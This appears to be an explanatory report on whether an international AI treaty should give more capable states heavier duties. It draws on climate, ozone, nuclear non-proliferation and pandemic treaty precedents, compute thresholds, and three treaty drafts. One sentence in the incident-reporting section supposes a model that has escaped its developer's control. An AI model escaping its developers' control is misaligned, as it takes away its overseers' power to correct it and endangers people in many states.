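# Different obligations for states at different capability levels in an AI treaty

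## What it means to give treaty parties different duties

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that is binding under international law. Many treaties place the same duties on every member. Others divide their members into groups with different duties, deadlines, inspections, benefits or votes. International lawyers call this differentiation, and climate, ozone and nuclear treaties all contain some form of it. Since 2023, researchers and advocacy groups have published drafts of treaties on advanced AI. Anyone who writes or judges such a draft has to decide whether the states with the most computing power and the strongest models should owe more than the others.

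No treaty in force sorts states by their AI capacity, so the evidence on how one would work is indirect. It comes from treaties in other fields, drafts that no government has adopted, and hypothetical cases.

### How a treaty binds

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Consent usually takes two steps. A government's representative signs the text to signal support, and the state then accepts it as binding by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it does not have to carry out the treaty's duties. The treaty also has to enter into force, typically once a set number of states have ratified it.

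A state owes nothing under the treaty until it joins, even if the treaty sets very heavy duties for the most capable states. Companies cannot become parties to a treaty of this kind. A developer (the company, laboratory or public body that trains a model) gets its duties from the national law that a party passes to meet its treaty obligations.

A tier is a group of treaty parties that share one set of duties. In this report, the upper tier always means the states with the most AI capacity. Common duties bind every party, whatever its tier. Many treaties sort parties into tiers in annexes, which are attachments that have the same legal force as the main text but that parties can sometimes amend by a quicker procedure. An annex may contain a list that names the states in a tier. A treaty can instead use a criterion, which is a measurable test that decides which tier a state is in.

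Tiers are compatible with the sovereign equality of states, a founding principle of the UN Charter, though they can seem at odds with it. Sovereign equality concerns legal standing, meaning that no state can legislate for another and each has the same power to accept or refuse an obligation. It does not guarantee that their obligations will match. When one state cedes a strip of land and its neighbour pays for it, the two take on different duties as legal equals. A state that accepts a place in the upper tier of an AI treaty likewise takes on different duties from other parties while remaining their legal equal.

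This argument depends on how freely each state consented. The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state concluded it under an unlawful threat or use of force. The conference that negotiated the convention condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration but left it out of the treaty text. A small state that joined an AI treaty mainly to avoid losing access to advanced chips would probably have consented in the legal sense, but its government might still regard the bargain as unfair.

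### Five things that can differ

Duties differ most visibly in what they require. The Kyoto Protocol (1997) set a numerical limit on greenhouse-gas emissions for each industrialised country listed in an annex, while developing countries joined without a limit. This difference reflected the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), under which all states share a duty to address a problem but must contribute different amounts.

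A treaty can also give all parties the same duty but different deadlines. Under the Montreal Protocol (1987), which covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, industrialised countries had to end their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons by 1996, apart from some essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010.

A treaty can also set different verification rules for different parties. Verification covers the declarations, inspections and monitoring by which parties find out whether others comply. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency on all their peaceful nuclear material. The treaty does not require this of the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967, although all five have since voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to inspectors.

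A fourth variable is the help that some parties give others. In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided to set up a fund to cover the agreed extra costs that developing countries face in giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. Richer countries pay into the fund.

Finally, parties can have an unequal say in running the treaty. Each year the outgoing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reserves seats on the next board for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, while other members have to be elected.

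A drafter can set each kind of duty separately. A treaty could, for instance, apply one prohibition to every state but require inspections only in those with large data centres. Greater capacity does not always bring heavier duties. Under the Kyoto Protocol the industrialised states carried more of the burden, whereas under the Non-Proliferation Treaty the states with nuclear weapons face less inspection. Supporters of heavier duties for the upper tier of an AI treaty can cite Kyoto as a precedent, but opponents are likely to cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

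### Units of computing power

To sort states by AI capacity, treaty drafters need something they can measure. The usual candidate is computation, which is measured in two easily confused units.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A developer trains a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters. Training compute is the total number of operations that this takes. For the common kind of language model, a rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training data. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would need:

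6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing hardware based on the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. The H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. A newer chip twice as fast counts as two. Real training runs reach only part of the peak speed. At 40 per cent of it, 20,000 H100s would take about 87 days to train the hypothetical model above.

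Training compute measures the computation used to train one model, while H100-equivalents measure the stock of chips that a company or country holds. The owner can use those chips to train AI models, run them for customers or forecast the weather. A treaty can attach a duty to either measure by setting a threshold, the value at which the duty begins to apply.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given time. Because the term is relative, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. A fixed FLOP threshold that covers only frontier models today may also cover many ordinary models in a few years.

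Training at the frontier takes tens of thousands of these chips or more, along with large amounts of electricity and many specialists. Only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, can assemble all of these. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary carried by the UN Innovation Network, the co-chairs of a 2026 UN meeting observed that persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop AI.

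### The law in December 2026

The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It adopted the convention in May 2024 after negotiations that also included the EU and 11 non-member countries, among them the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. States anywhere in the world can join the convention, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

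The convention is a useful precedent for grading duties by risk, but a poor one for grading states. Each party must take measures to give effect to the text, and Article 1 requires these to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Software that recommends films would presumably need little attention, while software that advises a judge on bail would need a good deal. The size of a country's AI industry does not affect the test, so Iceland and the United States would face the same one for the same system in the same use. A state with many risky systems will have more work to do, but it does not belong to a separate legal class.

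Duties under the convention can also vary because each party chooses how to deal with private companies. A party can apply the convention's principles to them directly or address the risks through other appropriate measures, and it must declare which. The Dutch Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces three different declarations. Norway will apply the convention's main chapters to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has opted for other measures, which it does not specify. The choice does not depend on a party's capacity and is the same for a state with a dozen AI companies as for a state with none.

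The convention is not yet in force in December 2026, so it binds nobody. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's register listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the EU had made on 15 May. The European Parliament had already consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest reported in *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more states had ratified the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before 2027. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have signed it, but China and India have not.

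The convention excludes national defence entirely, and the main UN forum on AI has a similar gap. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, limits the forum to the non-military domain. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, governments discuss military AI in the General Assembly, the Security Council and a separate series of summits on responsible military use. This division is awkward for a treaty with tiers because a data centre can serve an army as well as a company. Drafters who want to count a state's chips have to decide whether to include the military ones, and neither the convention nor the Dialogue offers a model for that.

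The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. One of its aims is broad participation. A 2024 UN report had found that 118 countries took part in none of the significant international initiatives on AI governance and that only seven, all developed, took part in all of them, according to Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025). The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries at the Geneva meeting, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026); other accounts put the number nearer 170.

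The Dialogue produced an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, dated 8 September, that places no obligations on anyone. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the forum's strength is bringing all countries together on formally equal terms, but that such a broad body struggles to agree on more than the minimum that every country accepts. The national statements support his view. Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns read them for EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) and found that states disagreed over whether human rights should be the basis for the discussion at all, and said very little about a forum that could keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. Their article identifies universal access to AI technology, together with the capacity to govern it, as the one theme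 on which commitments seemed possible. Of the five variables above, this is help, the part of a tiered treaty that requires the least from the states receiving it. The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

Some governments have since asked for much more. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland headed the signatories of a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set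 standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The signatories of the call do not rank states but divide the work by type of actor, with companies testing, governments coordinating and UN members building the institution. A capability threshold would depend on what a model can do, wherever its developer is, although in practice the first models to cross it would very likely come from the same few countries. The statement is political and creates no legal duties. It remains open to further endorsements, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were all absent from the signatories the day after its release, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

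A further declaration followed in Paris on 9 November, this time signed by ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as six governments. They affirmed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) that all actors are responsible and accountable "based on their role in this ecosystem". This is a loose form of differentiation, since a company that trains a frontier model plainly has a different role from a country that only uses one. But the signatories did not define the roles or set shared limits on risk. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks teeth. The US Treasury secretary took part in the talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

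## Choosing the reason for different duties

A drafter who wants to give some states heavier duties than others needs a reason, and the reason largely determines which states those are. There are four main candidates. Past contribution puts the heavier duties on the states that did most to create the problem. Present capacity puts them on the states with the money, skills and equipment to act, whoever caused it. Need for development gives poor states lighter duties, more time or outside help, because they have power grids and hospitals to build first. Present danger puts the duties wherever the hazardous activity is happening now, regardless of a state's income or record.

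In climate politics, contribution, capacity and need point at roughly the same countries, because the states that industrialised early both emitted the most and became rich. In AI the grounds come apart much sooner. Four hypothetical states show how:

| Hypothetical state | Past contribution | Present capacity | Need for development | Present danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, home to leading developers for a decade, strict safeguards | Heavy duties | Heavy duties | No relief | Heavy duties, unless safeguards count |
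| Middle-income, caught up within two years, careless developers | Light duties | Heavy duties | Some relief | Heavy duties |
| Rich, skilled regulators, few chips and no frontier developer | Light duties | Moderate duties | No relief | Light duties |
| Poor, host to one foreign-owned data centre that trains frontier models | Light duties | Light duties | Full relief | Heavy duties |

A poor state that hosts AI training is a difficult case because its government may not employ anyone who can evaluate a model, yet a dangerous training run on its soil could threaten everybody. Danger is the only reason for different duties that applies to such a state.

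### From working hours to greenhouse gases

The most influential formula for combining these grounds is common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). Its origins go back to 1919, when the Treaty of Versailles set up the International Labour Organization. Article 405 required the body that drafts labour conventions to make allowance for countries where climate, "the imperfect development of industrial organisation" or other special circumstances made working conditions substantially different. Governments used the clause that year in their first convention, which limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week but allowed a 60-hour week in British India and 57 hours for most adult workers in Japan, and exempted China, Persia and Siam for the time being. These exceptions were based on each country's circumstances, not on any idea that Britain owed more because it had started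 the factory system.

The Rio Declaration of 1992, a non-binding statement from a UN conference on environment and development, introduced blame as a reason for different duties. Its Principle 7 bases developed countries' particular responsibility on both their contribution ("the pressures their societies place on the global environment") and their capacity ("the technologies and financial resources they command").

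Governments were more careful with the UN climate convention, which they negotiated in parallel and which would bind them. Article 3(1) asks parties to protect the climate in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and adds that developed countries should take the lead. The article explicitly mentions capacity but not contribution. According to Rajamani's *Untangling the Gordian knot* (2026), governments left contribution out deliberately. The preamble acknowledges that developed countries produced the largest share of emissions, but governments refused to base responsibility on that fact. The words "historical responsibility" appear only once in their later decisions, in a 2010 text from Cancún that the Mexican hosts drafted themselves and presented in the final hours on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

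The Paris Agreement (2015) kept the formula of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and added "in the light of different national circumstances", a phrase from a US–China statement the year before. The United States could say that the new words let the categories of states change over time, while China and India could say that they changed nothing, since capabilities had always evolved. Paris also dropped the lists of developed countries that earlier climate treaties relied on and let each state set its own contribution.

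### A legal principle or a negotiating formula

States and scholars disagree about whether common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) binds anyone outside the treaties that contain it. If CBDR were customary law (practice that states follow because they accept it as law) or a general principle of law, a developing country could invoke it even where an AI treaty left it out. If it is soft law, it can only guide states. The United States anticipated the stronger reading during the climate convention talks and proposed amendments to confine CBDR to that convention and phrase it as guidance.

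In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that CBDR guides the interpretation of other rules but "does not establish new obligations". Judge Xue wrote in a separate opinion that CBDR is a general principle directly applicable as law, but Rajamani finds no reasoning to support that view. Rajamani was counsel for Vanuatu in the case, so she is not hostile to the principle.

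The court named states' historical and current emissions as a criterion for sharing the burden, which the treaty texts had avoided for three decades. But it relied mainly on capacity to determine how much care each state owes under the general duty to prevent serious environmental harm. A state must use all the means at its disposal, and it must take more care as its capacity grows.

The opinion also took a position on which states count as developing. According to Badanova (2025), Argentina had argued that the 1992 categories still hold, while Japan and South Africa had said they change over time. The court agreed that a state's status "is not static". It described a spectrum, with a middle group of states that have developed considerably since 1992 and now emit a great deal. Judge Xue counted 110 developing states in that group, between 40 developed states and 44 least developed ones, and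 objected that the court had given no criteria for membership. Rajamani replies that the climate treaties have no criteria for any of their categories.

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) would give the drafter of an AI treaty a principle, but no test for deciding which states owe which duties. Its legal reach is also uncertain, because the court spoke only of treaties and customary rules "relating to the environment". That wording might cover data centres' use of water and electricity, but it does not obviously cover the training of a dangerous model. In an AI treaty, the phrase would have little force beyond what the parties gave it in the operative articles.

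### The attempt to carry it into health

Governments have already tried to apply CBDR outside environmental law, in the talks on a World Health Organization (WHO) pandemic agreement. The first full draft, from February 2023, listed it among the principles and based it on capacity. States with more resources relevant to pandemics, including factories for vaccines and medicines, should bear correspondingly more responsibility. Developing countries wanted to keep CBDR, but wealthier governments resisted, and the World Health Assembly adopted the agreement without it in May 2025. The principles in the final text include equity and solidarity, and the preamble acknowledges that different levels of development leave states with different capacities.

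The resistance to common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) rests on a serious objection. An outbreak can begin anywhere and spreads furthest where surveillance is weakest, so lighter duties for poor states could leave gaps where they would do the most harm. Supporters of CBDR would answer that a poor state needs money for laboratories however the treaty describes its duty.

The agreement still imposes unequal burdens, even without the phrase. Manufacturers that join a planned sharing system are to aim to make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. In practice, this burden falls on the countries that have the factories. States left the details to an annex they still had to negotiate. AI negotiators may find, as the health negotiators did, that it is easier to agree on who supplies what than on a principle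 that explains why.

### Historical responsibility for harm that has not happened

Past contribution is a suitable reason for giving states different duties on climate change because carbon dioxide accumulates. Part of a tonne emitted in 1900 is still in the air, so the record of past emissions shows who caused today's warming. According to figures Rajamani cites, developed countries produced 57 per cent of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, three developing regions together produced 28 per cent, and the least developed countries produced 0.4 per cent.

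Most of the harm that people fear from frontier AI lies in the future, and old models do not pile up in the same way. A language model from 2020 adds next to nothing to the danger of one trained today. The growth of training compute weakens the ground further. Suppose that the computation spent on training frontier models quadruples every year. If this year's total is 1, last year's was 1/4 and the year before that 1/16, so all years together come to:

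1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3

If training compute grows fourfold each year, the latest year accounts for three-quarters of all the training compute ever used. For growth by a factor of g a year, the share is 1 − 1/g, which is still half if compute only doubles annually. By contrast, a single year of carbon dioxide emissions is roughly 2 per cent of the total since 1850. A treaty that counted states' past training compute would therefore mostly measure their present capacity.

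Historical responsibility could still mean something narrower. A state might owe repair for past harm, such as underpaid labelling of training data or data centres' use of water in dry regions. It might be responsible for models whose weights, or parameters, its developers have released for download, since nobody can recall them and they do accumulate. Or it might owe something for having started a race that others felt they had to join. Some of these are good arguments for compensation, but they don't show where the next accident is likely to begin, and duties based on them would be light for a newcomer that reached the frontier last month.

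### Capacity or danger

Capacity is the least disputed reason for giving states different duties. Rajamani reports that all states acknowledge that differences in resources and capabilities justify different duties, even states that reject every other reason. Basing duties on capacity is also plainly fair, since each state has to do only what it can.

But capacity in AI includes both the ability to build powerful models and the ability to govern them, and these do not always go together. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, observed in November 2026 that many countries can neither develop AI nor test models that others have made. Citing the World Bank, he noted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries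 have six. A duty to run a national testing institute makes sense for a state that can govern AI, while a duty to let inspectors into large data centres makes sense for a state that can build powerful models.

Danger is a better basis for duties in a safety treaty, because danger is what the treaty exists to prevent. Duties based on danger would cover a newcomer with careless developers and a poor state with one very large data centre. But the parties would have to agree on how dangerous an activity is. If they judge danger by what a model can do, the same few states rank highest as would under capacity. If they also give credit for safeguards, a well-run state earns lighter duties, which is a useful incentive, but every grade then becomes a judgement of a government's competence, and few governments would accept a bad one from a rival.

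Danger is the better reason for prohibitions and for duties that a particular training run triggers, since a risky run is no safer in a poor country. Capacity is the better reason for duties that require money and expertise, such as funding the treaty's secretariat, testing other states' models or training their inspectors. Need for development is a reason to give states outside the upper tier time and help, but not a basis for deciding which states belong in that tier.

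### The case for CBDR in an AI treaty, and the case against

The most direct call to apply CBDR to AI came from civil society, in the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). Two coalitions from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published it in July, days before the first UN Global Dialogue. According to CADE, the Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26.

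By the coalitions' account, a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while poorer countries supply cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water and get little say and little of the gain. They treat the human and environmental harms as a common concern, which is the "common" half of CBDR. The "differentiated" half follows from rules on trade, tax and intellectual property that, in their view, move wealth from South to North and so prevent developing countries from building their own capacity. In the full text published by CIPESA (2026), they call for global commitments to fund locally led AI infrastructure and models in the South.

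This argument is stronger than an appeal to generosity. If the rules that enriched the leading states also hold the others back, help is closer to a debt than to a gift, and a donor cannot withdraw it at will. Website traffic also supports the claim of concentration. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites a RAND analysis in which American models drew about 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6 per cent. However, website visits measure use and are weak evidence of who owns the chips or who could cause a disaster.

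The coalitions use common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to determine which states should pay and which should receive funding. They do not propose stricter limits on training for the United States and China than for other states, and they separately ask for a worldwide moratorium on some uses of AI that threaten human rights. A drafter can cite them in support of a fund, but citing them in support of tiered safety duties would go beyond what they wrote.

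Even granting all this, the strongest argument against CBDR concerns China, which counts as a developing country under the climate convention. If an AI treaty imported the principle with its usual categories, China could claim lighter duties despite being one of the two leading AI powers, and the United States would have an excellent reason to stay out. New categories would avoid that, but negotiators would have to reopen a dispute over who is developed, who decides and who is to blame. Climate diplomats have been arguing about this since 1992, and AI negotiators may have far less time. Rajamani writes that in climate law, assigning fixed groups of duties to fixed groups of states "proved unpalatable" and led to the Kyoto Protocol's demise. States might also treat a differentiated duty as a weak one. Two judges in the climate case, Bhandari and Cleveland, warned against this, writing that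 CBDR is not a "get-out-of-jail card".

These objections count heavily against basing duties on historical blame or fixed categories, but much less against basing them on capacity. A drafter can write capacity into an article without using the phrase CBDR, for instance by requiring each party to contribute to testing in proportion to its computing power. However, developing countries have gained a good deal by invoking CBDR, and many would read its absence as a sign that help will be optional. A promise of funding in the operative text would probably reassure them more than the phrase in a preamble.

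### What governments said in September 2026

Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that raised AI when leaders met at the UN General Assembly that month, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Most of them talked about access, who writes the rules and the right to build. They did not address tiers directly, so their views on tiers must be inferred.

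Pakistan came closest to addressing this subject. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). He argued that if a few states set the pace while restrictions hold the others back, existing divides will widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion. He also wanted humans to limit the speed and nature of future AI capabilities, according to *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (Geo News, 2026). A treaty could place heavier duties on the upper tier without conflicting with these positions, but it would conflict with them if it froze the other tiers at their present level or created a council in which only the upper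 tier votes.

India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own priorities (Business Standard, *Nations should shape own AI ecosystems, says EAM Jaishankar at UNGA*, 2026). A country with India's ambitions would gain from lighter duties now but could reach the upper tier within the life of the treaty, so it would probably resist any threshold that seemed to limit latecomers. Malaysia's foreign minister argued that the Global South cannot simply host data centres while others make the decisions (IANS, *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*, 2026). If a treaty assigned tiers by the chips on a state's territory, a host country could end up with heavy duties for hardware that foreign companies control.

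In *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), published by Premium Times, Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's statement, asked for an energy transition that reflects "historical responsibility and capacity". Within a few paragraphs of that request, he discussed AI without invoking either principle. He said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," and invited the world to work with young Nigerians. The reason for different duties that best fits this position is the need for development. A Nigerian negotiator might accept a tiered treaty that left Nigeria's own developers alone and brought in investment, but Shettima did not demand that the leading AI states carry more of the safety burden.

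Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a technology affecting every state needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Unequal duties could satisfy this demand for a say in the rules, provided that all states negotiate them. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, was the only one of these leaders to ask for a treaty outright. He wanted a UN convention on AI that would create a common legal framework, but that wording leaves open whether every state would have the same duties. Türkiye has reason to care, since it once had to seek an amendment to the climate convention to get its name off a list of states that owe financial help.

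Barbados and the UN followed up with a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Gill had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power.

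## Deciding which duties bind everyone and which vary

Drafters can decide whether a duty should vary between states by asking what happens if one state does less than the rest. If a single breach can harm everybody, the duty must bind all states equally, because a lighter duty for any of them would defeat the purpose of the treaty. The duty can vary if harm builds up gradually from many contributions, since other states can then make up the difference.

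### A test for common duties

Economists draw a similar distinction between kinds of public good, which are benefits that people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide them. Some depend on the weakest contribution. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer gave the example of an imaginary round island where each resident builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so that stretch determines how safe the whole island is. Clean air depends instead on everyone's total pollution. Other goods depend only on the single best effort, as with a vaccine, which only one laboratory has to find.

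A small calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that each of ten states runs a 0.1 per cent risk every year of causing a disaster that would reach all of them. If the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1.0 per cent

Now suppose that the treaty gives one state lighter duties and its own risk rises to 10 per cent:

1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.9) ≈ 10.8 per cent

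Even if the other nine states cut their risk to zero, the total would fall only to 10 per cent. They could offset gradual harm much more easily. If ten states emit 10 units of a pollutant each and one gets permission to emit 20, the other nine can restore the old total by cutting about 1.1 units each.

The test shows whether all states must meet the same standard, but not who pays for meeting it. A common ban on very large training runs would restrict the United States heavily and barely affect a state without large data centres. A poor state that hosts a foreign company's data centre might need money and inspectors from abroad to enforce the same ban.

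Which duties should bind every state also depends on whether a single model could do worldwide harm, which is disputed. Someone who thinks the main dangers of AI are lost jobs, biased decisions and rising electricity use will find few duties that all states must share, since those harms build up country by country.

### Applying the test

A ban on dangerous training is the clearest case for a common duty, if such training could cause a global catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue from that premise in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone,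 the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Exempting states outside the upper tier would therefore make the ban effective for only a short time.

The security of model weights passes the test for a similar reason. A thief who steals a model's weights once can copy them without limit. Attackers with the weights can also strip out safety filters or train the model further for harmful uses, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Every site that holds the weights of a covered model should therefore meet the same security standard, even in a country with a small cybersecurity budget. The same reasoning applies to deliberate release, since making one developer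 guard its weights would achieve very little if another could publish equally dangerous ones.

An AI treaty could require urgent incident warnings from every state and detailed statistics only from states that can collect them. A yearly count of minor failures is still useful if incomplete, so a gap in one country's figures does limited damage. But if a model has escaped its developer's control, a delay of a few hours by one government in warning the others could hurt them all. The International Health Regulations (2005) divide reporting duties in a similar way. Every state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency, but states that needed longer to build the required surveillance systems could obtain extra years.

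Safety testing also involves two duties. The requirement that a dangerous model pass certain tests before release should bind every state, because a state that waives the tests exposes everyone to the model. The duty to run a testing institute can vary. Working out how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is a best-effort good, since one capable institute can do it and share the method. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional institutes to serve states without their own, and expect that institutes would need to recognise one another's results.

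States' funding duties can vary freely, because a dollar buys the same thing whichever state pays it. The United Nations already sets its members' shares of the regular budget according to their capacity to pay, and those shares range from 0.001 per cent to 22 per cent.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its unkept promise

When a duty can vary, the drafter has to decide which states get the heavier version. Climate treaties have placed it on more capable states. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does nearly the reverse by letting five states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep their nuclear weapons and putting the main prohibition on everyone else.

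| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them | No duty |
| II | No duty | Must not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Must not supply nuclear material or special equipment to other states without safeguards | Same export rule; must also accept safeguards on all their own peaceful nuclear material |
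| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy; those able to help others must cooperate | Same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | Same |

The test for common duties only partly supports the design of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each additional nuclear power adds to the danger for everyone, so the ban on acquiring weapons had to cover every state that lacked them. But the five existing arsenals also endangered everyone, and applying the test consistently would have banned them too. The five states that held them would not have joined such a treaty. The other states accepted an unequal ban in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV and a promise of disarmament talks under Article VI.

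States without nuclear weapons have long complained that the nuclear powers did not keep their promise, in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to negotiate disarmament. The duties that the non-nuclear states accepted in Articles II and III took effect at once, and inspectors can check them. Article VI sets no deadline or warhead limit and provides for no inspections. It also applies to all parties, so a nuclear power can argue that the responsibility is shared. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the duty includes concluding the negotiations. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the duty in the same court in 2014, but the judges dismissed the cases for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on disarmament itself. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its parties,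 but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

The nuclear powers can partly defend their record by pointing to the fall in the world's stock of warheads, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But most of that fall came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from each side's unilateral decisions, and thousands of warheads remain more than half a century after the NPT entered into force.

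Scher and colleagues note that the NPT generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. An AI treaty on the same pattern would let the United States and China continue frontier training and forbid it elsewhere. Pakistan's foreign minister warned against such gatekeeping in September 2026. If drafters chose this pattern anyway, they should specify how much the upper tier must do, by when, and who will inspect it, as Articles II and III of the NPT do for non-nuclear states. They could also let the lower tier's duties lapse if the upper tier missed its deadline, a remedy the NPT lacks.

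### Who owes what in three AI drafts

No prominent draft of an AI treaty copies the NPT's rule, which bars only some states from acquiring nuclear weapons. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), the earliest of the three considered here, borrows from the NPT but does not divide states into two classes. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals published from 2023 onwards and then recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty". MIRI's draft followed in November 2025.

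| Draft | What stops | What continues under oversight | Who changes the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for every party | Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, under national rules | A yearly conference of all parties reviews them; a future agency would adjust them |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Any model above a threshold whose risk AI safety institutes find unacceptable | Other models above the threshold, for which the draft gives no figure | AI safety institutes |
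| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP, for every party | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The United States and China |

Nearly every duty in the 2023 draft begins with the words "Each State Party", yet the burden would have been very unequal. The draft prohibits developing, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released eight months before the draft appeared, had already taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own proposal. The United States would have had to shut down its best commercial models, while most states would have given up nothing they had built. The lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would have applied much more widely. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of peak speed performs that many operations in about a month, so a university laboratory with one good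 chip could have come under the rules.

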